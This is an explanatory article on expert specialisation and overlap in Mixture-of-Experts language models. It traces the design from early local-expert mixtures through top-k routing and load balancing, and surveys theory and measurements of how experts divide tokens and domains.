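# Expert Specialisation and Overlap in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models

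## From local models to expert layers in language models

A Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) language model is a neural network for text in which certain layers hold many small networks, called experts, side by side, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. A small component called the router ("gate" or "gating network" in older work) scores the experts for every token, and the highest-scoring experts run. The main attraction of this design is that the model can hold a very large number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, while the computation per token stays modest. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three open models. OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 experts in a layer and runs 8 of them on each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 and runs 8, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 64 and runs 6, plus 2 shared experts that run on every token.

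Wang and colleagues find that MoE models use the same experts for many subjects. They therefore dispute what they describe as the common assumption, suggested by the word "expert", that one group of experts specialises in mathematics and another in law. Whether such findings count against the idea behind the architecture depends on what that idea originally was and on what "overlap" means, since researchers use the word for at least three different things.

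### Local models and a gate

The idea comes from function approximation. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, compared local and global methods. Local methods, such as lookup tables, fit each small neighbourhood of the input space separately, which takes few training trials but a lot of storage. Global methods, such as polynomials, fit one function to the whole space, need less storage and may generalise better. Jacobs and Jordan sought a compromise in which a few networks of moderate size are each responsible for one region. Jordan and Jacobs, in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, explained why the data should determine the regions. If the target function has a jump, two models on either side of it fit better than one model that bends across it, but where the function is simple over a wide stretch, one model is better than many small ones.

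*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) added an argument about interference. When a single network learns several subtasks, weight changes that help with one tend to worsen performance on others. If a gate instead allocates each case to one or a few separate experts, an error changes only the weights of those experts and the gate. The paper calls experts "local" in two senses: each expert's weights are decoupled from those of the others, and each expert will often handle only a small region of the input space. The first can hold without the second. Assigning training cases to experts at random would keep the weight changes separate, but no expert would have a region of its own.

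Their small experiment used the first two formants (resonant frequencies of the vocal tract) of four vowels from 75 speakers, 50 for training and 25 for testing. The vowels form two pairs, and the classes within each pair overlap. Each expert could draw only one straight line. The gate initially weighted all experts equally, and their lines all moved toward the same compromise. Once some experts received more error from one pair than from the other, their lines diverged and each expert specialised in one pair. Mixtures of 4 or 8 experts reached the target error after about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks with roughly as many parameters. Every system reached 90% accuracy on the test speakers, so in this case dividing the task sped up training without improving accuracy.

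A mixture was also more accurate than a single network on a harder task with ten vowels. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, measured training error rates of 13.9% for the mixture and 21.8% for the single network when both received only the formants. After training, the gate nearly always put a weight close to 1 on one expert per case. How it divided the cases depended heavily on its input. Given only the formants, it grouped vowels by tongue position. Given the speaker's identity as well, it grouped speakers roughly into men, women and children, with one expert taking 84% of the men and another taking 87% of the children. The same recordings could therefore be divided in more than one reasonable way.

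Some sharing between neighbouring regions was part of the design from early on. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993; published in *Neural Computation* in 1994) arranged gates and linear experts in a tree and gave the regions soft boundaries, so that one data point can lie in several regions at once. Jordan and Jacobs chose soft boundaries because splitting the data leaves each local model with fewer and less spread-out points, which makes its estimates less stable. Letting each model also use data from neighbouring regions makes these estimates more stable.

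### A worked example

Take the absolute value, $|x|$, as the function to learn. No straight line fits it, but two lines do, if a gate decides which of them counts where. Let the first expert compute $x$ and the second $-x$, with gate weights

$$g_1(x)=s(2bx),\qquad g_2(x)=1-s(2bx),\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $s$ is the logistic function, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, and $b$ sets how steep the climb is. The weighted sum of the two experts is

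$$x\,s(2bx)-x\,\bigl(1-s(2bx)\bigr)=x\,\bigl(2s(2bx)-1\bigr)=x\tanh(bx).$$

With $b=10$, the first expert has weight 0.88 at $x=0.1$, and the output is about 0.076 instead of 0.1. At $x=1$ the output is almost exactly 1. The largest error is about 0.028, near $x=\pm0.064$, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/b$. At $b=0$ the gate gives both experts half the weight everywhere, so the output is 0 for every $x$. Jordan and Jacobs describe the same behaviour for any two experts with a gate of this kind. The split between the experts becomes sharper as the size of the difference between the gate's two weight vectors grows, and when the difference is zero the output is a fixed average of the two experts.

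Each expert here is accurate only on its own side. At $x=-1$ the first expert returns $-1$, an error of 2, but this barely affects the output because the gate gives that expert a weight of about two in a billion. As $b$ grows, the neighbouring points $-0.01$ and $0.01$ go mainly to different experts, while $0.01$ and $1$ share one. This is intended, because the cases in a group should share a relationship between input and output that one local model can capture. Hinton stresses in the lecture slides *Mixtures of Experts* that the aim is not to find clusters of similar inputs.

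### Blended errors and separate errors

So far the experts were given, but in training, gradient descent has to find them by repeatedly changing each weight in the direction that lowers an error. The choice of error matters a great deal. Here $d$ is the desired output, $o_i$ is the output of expert $i$, $p_i$ is its gate weight, $a_i$ is the gate's score before the softmax (the function that turns scores into positive weights with sum 1), and $\bar o=\sum_i p_i o_i$ is the blend. Jacobs and colleagues criticised the first error below, which earlier systems had used, and proposed the other two.

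| What the error compares with the target | Error | Gradient for expert output $o_i$ | Gradient for gate score $a_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blended output | $\lVert d-\bar o\rVert^2$ | $-2p_i(d-\bar o)$ | $-2p_i(d-\bar o)\cdot(o_i-\bar o)$ |
| Each expert's own output | $\sum_i p_i\lVert d-o_i\rVert^2$ | $-2p_i(d-o_i)$ | $p_i\bigl(\lVert d-o_i\rVert^2-\sum_j p_j\lVert d-o_j\rVert^2\bigr)$ |
| Each expert's own output, as a mixture of probabilities | $-\log\sum_i p_i e^{-\frac12\lVert d-o_i\rVert^2}$ | $-h_i(d-o_i)$ | $p_i-h_i$ |

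In the last row, $h_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the sum inside the logarithm. It is the probability that expert $i$ produced the target, given both the input and the target.

Suppose the target is 1, expert A outputs 0.8, expert B outputs 2, and each has half the weight. The blend is 1.4, which is too high, so the blended error pushes both outputs down. This moves A further from the target, because its gradient depends on the blend's error rather than its own. Under the second error, A moves up and B moves down, each towards 1. Jacobs and colleagues say that experts "cooperate" under the blended error and "compete" under the other two. With the blended error, each expert has to cancel the error the others leave, so a change in one changes the task of the rest, and training tends towards solutions that use many experts per case. With the other two errors, each expert has to produce the whole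 answer, and the gate shifts weight to experts that do better than the weighted average.

The two squared errors are closer relatives than they look. For any outputs and any gate weights,

$$\sum_i p_i\lVert d-o_i\rVert^2=\lVert d-\bar o\rVert^2+\sum_i p_i\lVert o_i-\bar o\rVert^2 .$$

The competitive error is the blended error plus a penalty for disagreement among the experts that have weight. In the case above it is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The penalty is zero only if those experts agree or the gate puts all its weight on one expert. The blended error has no such penalty. If one expert computes $|x|+h(x)$ and another $|x|-h(x)$, with equal weights, the blend is exactly $|x|$ for any function $h$, even if neither expert resembles $|x|$. We can therefore infer very little about the individual experts from a low blended error.

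Jacobs and colleagues preferred the third error because it speeds up the sorting. Suppose the gate starts with equal weights and every expert is more than one unit from the target. Under the second error, the worst-fitting expert gets the largest gradient. Under the third, the factor $h_i$ falls so fast with distance that the best-fitting expert learns fastest. A gradient analysis in *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (2021) points to a related weakness of blended training. When a classifier trains on the experts' weighted output, the gradients for the gate and experts vanish once the combined prediction is right, so an expert that contributed to it receives little further training on that case.

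### The expert layer in a language model

Early mixtures of experts were whole models, in which the gate and the experts together made the prediction. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) instead placed the mixture between other layers of a language model and applied it to every position in the text. The mixture had thousands of experts, but only a few ran at each position. That language model was recurrent, an older type of network. Current MoE models are Transformers, and their experts replace the feed-forward network that an ordinary Transformer layer applies to each token.

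1. It receives the token's hidden state $x$, the vector that represents the token, in its context, at that depth of the model.
2. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights and so produces one score per expert, $E$ scores in all.
3. Top-k routing keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. A softmax turns scores into weights $g_i$. Some models apply it to all $E$ scores before the selection, others only to the $k$ that remain.
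4. Each selected expert, a small feed-forward network, computes its output $f_i(x)$, and the layer adds these up:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,f_i(x).$$

5. Where the model has shared experts, it adds their outputs too, for every token. *EMO* (2026) describes the layer in this general form.

The sum in step 4 looks like the mixture of 1991, and as a formula for the output it is. The classic systems also combined their experts' answers in a weighted sum when they made predictions. What changed is the error. A language model trains on how well it predicts the next token, and that error, call it $\mathcal L$, reaches the experts only through $y$. By the chain rule, the gradient for expert $i$ is

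$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial f_i}=g_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial y}.$$

All the selected experts get the same direction of change in their outputs, scaled by their gate weights. The blended error, which Jacobs and colleagues set aside because it does not encourage localisation, has the same structure. A layer in the middle of a deep network cannot use the competitive errors directly, because they require a target $d$ for each expert, and training text provides no targets for intermediate layers.

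Modern experts may still divide the work, because top-k routing restores much of the old separation. Experts outside the top $k$ do not run on a token, so they get no gradient from its next-token error and their weights are not disturbed. The $k$ experts that run together remain coupled, but when one of them carries nearly all the weight, the disagreement term in the identity above is close to zero and the blended and separate errors are nearly equal. Shazeer and colleagues, who trained on the blended error, reported that their experts tended to become highly specialised by syntax and meaning. By contrast, *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) found that the original training approach failed to produce a balanced or intuitive division even of handwritten digits, with five experts and 10,000 images. When the images mixed digits with pictures of clothing, one expert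 learned classes from both. The form of the error therefore affects how likely experts are to specialise, but only examining trained models can show how they divided the work.

Modern expert layers also differ from the earlier local models in using load balancing, which is any training rule that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. Without it, the router tends to favour the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explain that favoured experts train faster and their outputs improve, so the router selects them still more often. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes the same outcome in current systems, with a few busy experts and many that are almost idle. Unused experts waste parameters. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because different processors hold different experts and some wait while others work. A common form of load balancing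 adds a penalty to the next-token error.

Early mixtures could work well with some experts unused. In the four-vowel task, only 2 or 3 of the 4 or 8 experts kept any noticeable weight, and Nowlan and Hinton counted this pruning among the reasons their mixtures generalised well. An early mixture could use as many experts as the problem had parts, whereas a balanced layer must use all 64 or 128, whether or not the text divides into that many parts of similar size.

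### The classic view as four claims

Most accounts of MoE models run several ideas together under "specialisation". The classic view, in the form that matters for language models, comes to this:

1. Inputs fall into distinct regions.
2. The router gives each region its own expert or experts.
3. Each expert fits a function that holds only in its region.
4. The model performs well because of this division.

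This view is still current. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) defines a "well-behaved" MoE layer as one whose experts are functionally disjoint on the tokens and whose routing is decisive. This roughly turns claims 2 and 3 into a training goal. In theoretical work, *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) proves that a router can discover clusters in suitable artificial data. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats routing as a partition of the input space that works well when its regions match those where different experts have an advantage.

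The first claim has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker reading is that different functions suit different parts of the input space. This is true of $|x|$ even if the inputs are spread evenly along the line, with no gap at zero. This reading was enough for the papers of the early 1990s. The stronger reading is that the inputs form clusters, groups whose members lie close together and apart from the rest. People who discuss domains (human labels for the source or subject of a text, such as code or law) often assume the stronger reading, and also that the clusters match the labels.

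Counts of which tokens the router sends to each expert can support claim 2, but they can't establish claim 3, because an expert that receives only legal text might compute something that would work just as well on recipes. Testing claim 3 requires running experts on inputs that the router would have sent elsewhere, or examining what they compute. In the $|x|$ example, the test is easy and clearly shows that each expert is badly wrong outside its half of the line.

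The fourth claim is that MoE models do well because they divide the task into local functions. A serious rival explanation is that they simply have more parameters for the same computation. Shazeer and colleagues compared language models that all used about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word. A model with 4 experts, all of them always active, did about as well as ordinary networks. A model with 4,096 experts, 4 of them active at a time, had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word). But it also had about a thousand times as many expert parameters, so the comparison shows that a large pool of experts helps without showing whether the division into local functions is the reason.

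Theory offers claim 4 some help, though less than one might hope for. He and colleagues prove that even constant experts, each of which returns one fixed number whatever the input, can approximate any continuous function of bounded size on a unit cube as closely as one likes under top-k routing, provided there are enough of them. They also bound the error for a fixed number of experts. Take functions on a cube with $d$ dimensions whose slope never exceeds $L$. With $E$ constant experts and $k$ active, the worst-case error of the best such mixture is at most

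$$\frac{L\sqrt d}{2\,\lfloor (E/k)^{1/d}\rfloor},$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For a single constant the worst case is $L\sqrt d/2$, as long as the functions may vary enough to reach it. Put in OLMoE's numbers, $E=64$ and $k=8$. In one dimension the bound is eight times smaller than for the single constant. In three dimensions it is half as large, and from four dimensions on the guaranteed gain is nil. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This is a limit of the guarantee, not a measurement of real models, whose experts are far richer than constants and whose hidden states may crowd into a small part of the space. But the general theorem that local mixtures can approximate anything gives no reason to expect that a few dozen regions will do much in a space of that size. If they do, it's because language has structure that suits them, and that is an empirical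 matter.

### Three senses of overlap

In the first sense, experts overlap when one token goes to several of them. This always happens when $k$ is greater than 1, so on its own it doesn't show what a model has learned. The average expert receives 8/64, or 12.5%, of all tokens in its layer in OLMoE, and 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A more informative test is whether particular pairs of experts share more tokens than expected from these averages.

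In the second sense, two experts overlap when they have similar token distributions, meaning that each kind of token makes up about the same share of what they receive. This is independent of the first sense. Two experts may each receive half commas and half "the" but share all of those occurrences or none of them, because the router uses hidden states, and a comma in a contract has a different hidden state from a comma in a poem. *Same-Expert Iteration Improves a Translation MoE Where Expert Communication Does Not* (2026) distinguishes the two senses. Its experts receive markedly different mixes of tokens, especially in early layers, but all the experts selected for any single token get the same input.

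In the third sense, one expert processes tokens from several domains. People most often mean this when they say that experts fail to specialise, and it is the easiest sense to misread. An expert that receives only commas will be active in law, biology and fiction, so it is a generalist by domain even though it is extremely narrow by token. Conversely, two experts may both process only biology text and share no words.

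Only the second and third senses bear directly on claim 2, and how much they do depends on which space the regions are in. The comma expert counts against the claim if the regions are areas of subject matter, but it may be a perfect example of the claim if they are regions of the hidden-state space.

### Measuring overlap

For sets, the usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of members that two sets have in common divided by the number in either:

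$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 for sets with no members in common to 1 for identical sets. Wang and colleagues apply it to the third sense of overlap by comparing the $k$ experts with the most routing weight in each of two domains. If $k$ is 8 and the domains share 6 of their experts, the union has 10 members and the similarity is 0.6. Two random sets of 8 out of 64 experts would have a similarity of about 0.07. The measure ignores how much weight each expert carries, so an expert that barely ranks in the top $k$ counts as much as one that receives most of the weight.

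For distributions, the standard choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the token distributions of two experts and $M=\frac12(P+Q)$ their midpoint. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\Vert\,M),\qquad D(P\,\Vert\,M)=\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)},$$

with the sum running over all kinds of token $t$ that occur. Logarithms to base 2 put the result between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions without a token in common. With natural logarithms one divides by $\ln 2$ to get the same normalised scale, as the translation study does.

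Suppose half the tokens one expert receives are commas and half are "the", while another expert receives half commas and half "of". The midpoint is half commas, a quarter "the" and a quarter "of". For the first expert, the commas contribute $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.5)=0$ and "the" contributes $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25)=0.5$. The second expert also gives 0.5, so the divergence, which is the average of the two, is 0.5. It is below the maximum of 1 because half the tokens each expert receives are commas.

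Papers use the same name for different calculations, so published figures need care. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports the square root of the divergence, which would turn the 0.5 above into 0.71. It also compares in the other direction, measuring how differently two linguistic categories spread over the experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares each expert with the average of its layer instead of with another expert, which lowers the numbers because the average includes the expert's own tokens. If a layer has two experts that receive equally many tokens, one only commas and the other only "the", the divergence between them is 1, but the divergence between either expert and the layer average is 0.31, a gap that narrows when there are many experts.

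Small samples, by contrast, raise the divergence. An expert that has received only ten tokens cannot match the frequencies of a vocabulary of thousands, so it will look specialised even if the router sent those tokens at random. *The Expert Strikes Back* corrects for this by calculating the divergence that a random expert with the same number of tokens would show, and subtracting it. Without such a correction, a high divergence may mean only that an expert was rarely used. A low divergence is also ambiguous, because two experts may receive the same words in quite different contexts, which word counts cannot detect.

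## Synthetic data where experts do recover the clusters

The best evidence for the classic view comes from artificial data, because researchers know its clusters and can check whether the experts found them. Chen and colleagues built such a test for classification. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) presents one for regression, where the model predicts a number. Both papers prove that a certain kind of single network fails at the task, and that gradient descent can train a mixture that succeeds by giving each cluster its own group of experts. All four claims of the classic view hold in these settings, so their relevance to language models depends on how much the result owes to the design of the data.

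### A label that depends on the cluster

An input in Chen and colleagues' data is a collection of vectors, called patches, in no fixed order. The task is to predict a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Each of the $K$ clusters has a centre signal $c_k$ and a label signal $v_k$, and all these signals are unit vectors at right angles to one another. An example from cluster $k$ contains these patches:

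- $y\alpha v_k$, the cluster's own label signal, whose sign gives the label
- $\beta c_k$, the centre signal, which is the same for both labels
- $\epsilon\gamma v_{k'}$, a misleading label signal from another cluster, with a random sign $\epsilon$
- random noise in all remaining patches

The strengths $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are random positive numbers. Only the centre signal shows which of the two label signals determines the label. For example, when $\alpha=\beta=\gamma=1$, an input that contains $+v_1$ and $-v_2$ has the label $+1$ if it also contains $c_1$, and $-1$ if it contains $c_2$. The labels are reversed for an input with $-v_1$ and $+v_2$.

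Any function that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores, $F(x)=\sum_p f(x^{(p)})$, gets at least one of the four inputs wrong. Replacing $c_2$ with $c_1$ changes the total by $f(c_1)-f(c_2)$ whatever the other patches are, but the total would have to rise in the first case and fall in the second for all four answers to be correct. The argument extends to random strengths if $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ follow the same distribution. The misleading sign contradicts the label half the time, and at least a quarter of the answers in that half are wrong, so the error rate is at least 1/8.

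The bound applies to two-layer convolutional networks of any width and with any activation function, and to averages of such networks, because they score each patch separately and add up the scores. It does not apply to a network that can combine patches, for example through attention. A mixture is also not subject to the bound, because the router uses the centre signal to select the scoring function for the other patches.

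### How each cluster gets its experts

Chen and colleagues prove their positive result for experts with the activation function $z^3$, with one expert active per input. For $K$ clusters, the mixture needs more than $K$ experts, on the order of $K\log K\log\log d$, where $d$ is the dimension of a patch. As $d$ grows, the test error then tends to zero with probability tending to 1. The experts fall into $K$ groups, one for each cluster. Every expert is almost always right on its group's cluster, and the router sends nearly all examples of that cluster to the group.

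Early routing is almost random, because the router's weights start at zero and training adds random noise to its scores. The division starts from each expert's random initial weights, which happen to align slightly better with one label signal than with the others. The gradient of $z^3$ is proportional to $z^2$, so an alignment grows roughly in proportion to its own square. If an expert's alignments with two label signals start at 0.10 and 0.08, the second will have reached only 0.29 when the first reaches 1. In a linear expert, the gradient does not depend on the alignment, so both alignments grow at the same speed and the second will have reached 0.98 when the first reaches 1.

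Once the experts differ, the router learns to give each expert a higher score on the inputs that expert gets right. These inputs share a centre signal. Their label signals are positive as often as negative, so they cancel out for a linear router. In the trained weights, Chen and colleagues found that the router had learned the centre signals and the experts had learned the label signals.

The theorem requires more experts than clusters so that no cluster is left out. If each expert's initial preference were an independent random choice among four clusters, 4 experts would cover all the clusters in 9% of cases, 8 experts in 62% and 16 experts in 96%. In practice, training works with fewer experts than the theorem requires. For a visual demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained models with 4 experts on 1,600 points from 4 clusters, then plotted another 1,600 points in two dimensions, coloured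 by expert. The colours matched the clusters with nonlinear experts but not with linear ones.

Larger tests used 16,000 training examples, 16,000 test examples, four clusters and eight experts. The dispatch entropy in the table measures how mixed the clusters are among the examples each expert receives. It is 0 if every expert receives only one cluster, and about 1.39 if every expert receives all four in equal amounts.

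| System | Accuracy, signals of equal strength | Dispatch entropy | Accuracy, stronger misleading signal | Dispatch entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear network | 74.81% | – | 68.71% | – |
| Single nonlinear network | 72.69% | – | 79.48% | – |
| Mixture of linear experts | 95.93% | 1.160 | 92.99% | 1.300 |
| Mixture of nonlinear experts | 99.99% | 0.008 | 99.46% | 0.098 |

In one run with 100% accuracy, four experts each received an entire cluster and the other four received no examples. In a run with linear experts, three experts received 94% of the examples, and each of the three received examples from all four clusters. Linear experts could in principle solve the task perfectly, with expert $k$ measuring $v_k$ and the router measuring the centres, but training did not reach this solution. Adding a load-balancing loss changed the linear experts' accuracy by less than one percentage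 point.

The linear mixture reached 96% accuracy where no single network of the stated form can exceed 87.5%, although its routing barely followed the clusters. High accuracy therefore does not show that a mixture has found the clusters, even when the data contain them.

Extra parameters do not explain the advantage of the mixtures here. The single networks had as many filters as a whole mixture, and giving them four times as many did not help in either setting of the table. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) also compares models with equal numbers of parameters. In its linear model, each input has a signal in only one block of features but noise in all of them. With ten equally common blocks, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the best single estimator shrinks every true coefficient to 50% of its size, because each block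 carries signal in only a tenth of the inputs. An expert that sees only the inputs for its block keeps 91%. The paper assumes nearly perfect routing, so its result is about the value of a clean division, not how a model would find one.

### Real images and text

On real images, Chen and colleagues found that mixtures of experts helped only where they expected clusters. A mixture of four experts did no better than a single network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With the ResNet18 architecture, the mixture reached 95.32% accuracy and the single network 95.51%. They then added a copy of each image rotated by 30 degrees and changed the task to identifying which images were rotated. In this task, the types of object form clusters unrelated to the label. The mixtures were between 2.8 and 4.4 percentage points more accurate than single networks, depending on the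 architecture. Each expert was as large as the single network, so the mixture's larger total size may account for some of this gain, although it brought no gain on the original task.

Their test on text was to predict the sentiment of reviews and posts in English, French and Russian. A pre-trained language model turned each text into one vector, and the vectors formed visible clusters by language. Accuracy rose from 74.13% for a single classifier to 76.22% for a mixture of four experts. One expert received 80% of the English texts and almost nothing else, and another received mostly French. But a third expert received 33% of the French texts, 43% of the Russian and 7% of the English. The experts only partly separated the three languages, even though languages are about as distinct as groups of text get.

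*Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) shows a similar pattern under conditions closer to those of language models, with load balancing and, in one variant, two active experts. Most experts were strongly associated with one or two image classes, while one or two experts handled many classes.

### A shared signal that cancels

Kawata and colleagues' task has a different difficulty. Inputs from cluster $c$ follow a normal distribution around a centre in the direction $v_c$, and the target is

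$$y=f_c(w_c\cdot x)+s_c\,g(w_g\cdot x)+\text{noise}.$$

Each cluster has its own function $f_c$, which depends on the input only along the direction $w_c$. All clusters share the function $g$ along the direction $w_g$, but with coefficients $s_c$ that sum to zero. With two clusters, for example, $g$ might have a positive coefficient in one and a negative coefficient in the other.

In a single network, the two clusters then pull the weights in opposite directions along $w_g$. These pulls nearly cancel, so the neurons turn towards the directions $w_c$ instead. Kawata and colleagues prove, for particular instances of the task, that no neuron ever aligns with $w_g$ much better than a random vector would, which in 200 dimensions means an alignment of about 0.07. Unlike the 1/8 bound, this result is about what gradient descent finds, and it assumes idealised training with unlimited data.

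The mixture learns the task in four stages:

1. **Initialisation.** Every expert has some neuron that happens to align best with one cluster's direction $w_c$. With on the order of $C\log C$ experts for $C$ clusters, each cluster is very likely to be the favourite of at least one expert.
2. **Exploration.** Only the experts train. An alignment grows in proportion to its own power $k^*-1$, where $k^*$, the information exponent, measures how hard the functions are to detect. For $k^*=4$, alignments that start at 0.10 and 0.08 have become 1 and 0.13 when the first is complete.
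3. **Router learning.** The experts stay fixed while the router takes one gradient step. Its scores on a cluster's centre become negative for all experts that favour other clusters, and positive for at least one expert that favours this cluster.
4. **Expert learning.** The experts start again from random weights, but each now receives inputs from one cluster. The shared signal no longer cancels, so the expert can learn both $f_c$ and its cluster's version of $g$. A final step fits the experts' output weights.

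The number of examples needed grows with the dimension as $d^{k^*-1}$, the same order as for learning a single function of this kind with an ordinary network. Most of the exploration must happen before the router can learn anything useful. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) summarises a similar, older result by Kang and Oh, in which the experts' roles stay alike when there are few training examples, and the gate divides the input space only when the number of examples exceeds a critical value.

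In this clean division, no two groups share inputs, but each group still has to learn the direction $w_g$ for itself. Experts can therefore compute partly the same thing even when their token distributions are entirely separate.

### The assumptions, checked against language

The table lists the main assumptions behind the two proofs and whether they hold for an expert layer in a language model.

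| Assumption | Chen and colleagues | Kawata and colleagues | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input belongs to one cluster | Yes, although one patch comes from another cluster | Yes | Does not hold |
| Few clusters | At most half as many as dimensions; 4 in the synthetic tests | A constant number as the dimension grows; 2 in the experiment | Probably does not hold |
| Clusters are equally common | Yes | Yes | Does not hold |
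| Separable centres | Centre and label signals are all at right angles | Centres are at right angles to all the task directions | Untested by these papers |
| More experts than clusters | Order $K\log K\log\log d$ | Order $C\log C$ | Untested, as the number of clusters is unknown |
| One active expert | Yes | At first; later, every expert with a non-negative score | Usually does not hold |
| No balancing loss | None in the proof | None | Usually does not hold |

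The first assumption is the hardest to defend for text. A comma in a French contract belongs with other commas, with other French text and with other legal text, and these groups only partly overlap. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studies toy models whose inputs combine many features, and finds that experts organise around coherent groups of features when the initialisation encourages it. The grouping also depends on whether the router assigns single tokens or whole sequences. Fan and colleagues (2024), cited in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), observed that routing single tokens often leads experts to specialise in shallow syntax, whereas routing whole sequences favours specialisation by subject matter.

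If $K$ clusters need $K\ln K$ experts, 64 experts would cover about 21 clusters, and 128 would cover about 36. These figures are rough because the constant in the theorems may differ from 1, but they are small compared with the variety of text. A deep model might handle many more clusters by combining experts from different layers. *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks* (2025) proves that deep mixtures can represent functions with exponentially many pieces, but leaves open whether training finds such functions.

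Newer theory has relaxed several of the other assumptions, though never all at once. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, train the gate and experts together instead of in stages. Their experts are linear and succeed on data where each cluster has its own linear function, so nonlinearity matters for Chen and colleagues' task but not for every mixture. Training maximises the probability of the data under the mixture, an objective close to the third error that Jacobs and colleagues considered. The theory requires the cluster centres to be very far apart. With 64 experts and 1,000 dimensions, the required distance is more than 250 standard deviations multiplied by a further large constant. Candocia and colleagues suspect that much of this requirement comes from their method of proof, and in their experiments a distance of 2 was enough.

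*Guided by the Experts* (Liao and Kyrillidis, 2025) draws its inputs from a single normal distribution, so they contain no clusters. A "teacher" mixture generates the targets, and a "student" mixture with more experts trains on the blended squared error, with all experts active. If the teacher's router and expert directions are all at right angles to one another, each teacher expert ends up with one student expert that matches it almost exactly, and the remaining student experts can be removed. This supports the weaker reading of the first claim, since local experts emerged without any gaps in the inputs. It also shows that the blended error does not rule out specialisation. However, the right-angle assumption is strong, and nothing guarantees that it holds for language.

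Having several active experts makes it harder to tell their contributions apart. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, bound the error in estimating individual experts from data that a mixture generated. The bound contains the factor $\Delta^{-(2k-2)}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two experts' functions and $k\ge2$ is the number of active experts. Halving the difference multiplies this factor by 4 with two active experts and by 16,384 with eight. With one active expert the factor disappears. These are upper bounds for an ideal statistical estimator, so gradient descent on real models may behave differently, but they suggest that top-1 proofs cover an unusually easy case. Kawata and colleagues switched from a fixed number of active experts to a threshold for a related reason. Their groups differ in size, so a fixed $k$ would either leave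 out suitable experts or bring in unsuitable ones.

Chen and colleagues kept experts in use without a balancing loss. Routing noise spread the examples across experts early in training, and normalised gradients made experts learn at the same speed however many examples they received. Adding an explicit balancing penalty can do harm, as Candocia and colleagues found when they fitted 16 experts to data with six clusters. Without a penalty, the router effectively used 6.09 experts when the clusters were equally common, and every run succeeded. A weak penalty raised that number to about 7 without lowering the success rate. Under stronger penalties, only 25% to 45% of runs succeeded, even though the clusters were equal in size. This is partly because there were more experts than clusters, so the model had to split clusters to use all 16 experts equally.

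Balance and specialisation are compatible in principle. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* proves that one can construct strongly specialised experts and a router that uses them all equally. The proof shows that such a configuration exists, but does not guarantee that training on text of uneven composition will reach it.

The architecture also differs. Both papers prove their results for a mixture that works directly on the input, whereas an expert layer in a language model receives a hidden state in which attention has already combined information from other tokens. The 1/8 bound does not apply to an ordinary feed-forward network in that position. *Mixture-of-Transformers Learn Faster* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds attention to nearly the same data model by making each expert a small Transformer block. It proves that the experts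 still specialise, with one active per input and training in stages. But the advantage it proves over a single Transformer is speed, with the number of steps needed to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$ growing as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. In the paper's experiments on simple real datasets, one expert was enough for all the tasks, and the router sent most of the data to a few experts. The experts divided the work only on more complex datasets.

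## Which domains and words each expert receives

Text, unlike artificial data, comes without known clusters, so researchers have to choose whether to count what each expert receives by source, language, word, part of speech or meaning. Counts by source usually show that each expert receives some text from every source, while counts by word, sometimes in the same model, show clear differences between experts.

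### The first counts

According to *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024), the ST-MoE study by Zoph and colleagues (2022) found that experts specialised in syntactic features in the model's encoder, which reads the input, but not in its decoder, which writes the output. This mattered for later work because most current language models have only a decoder.

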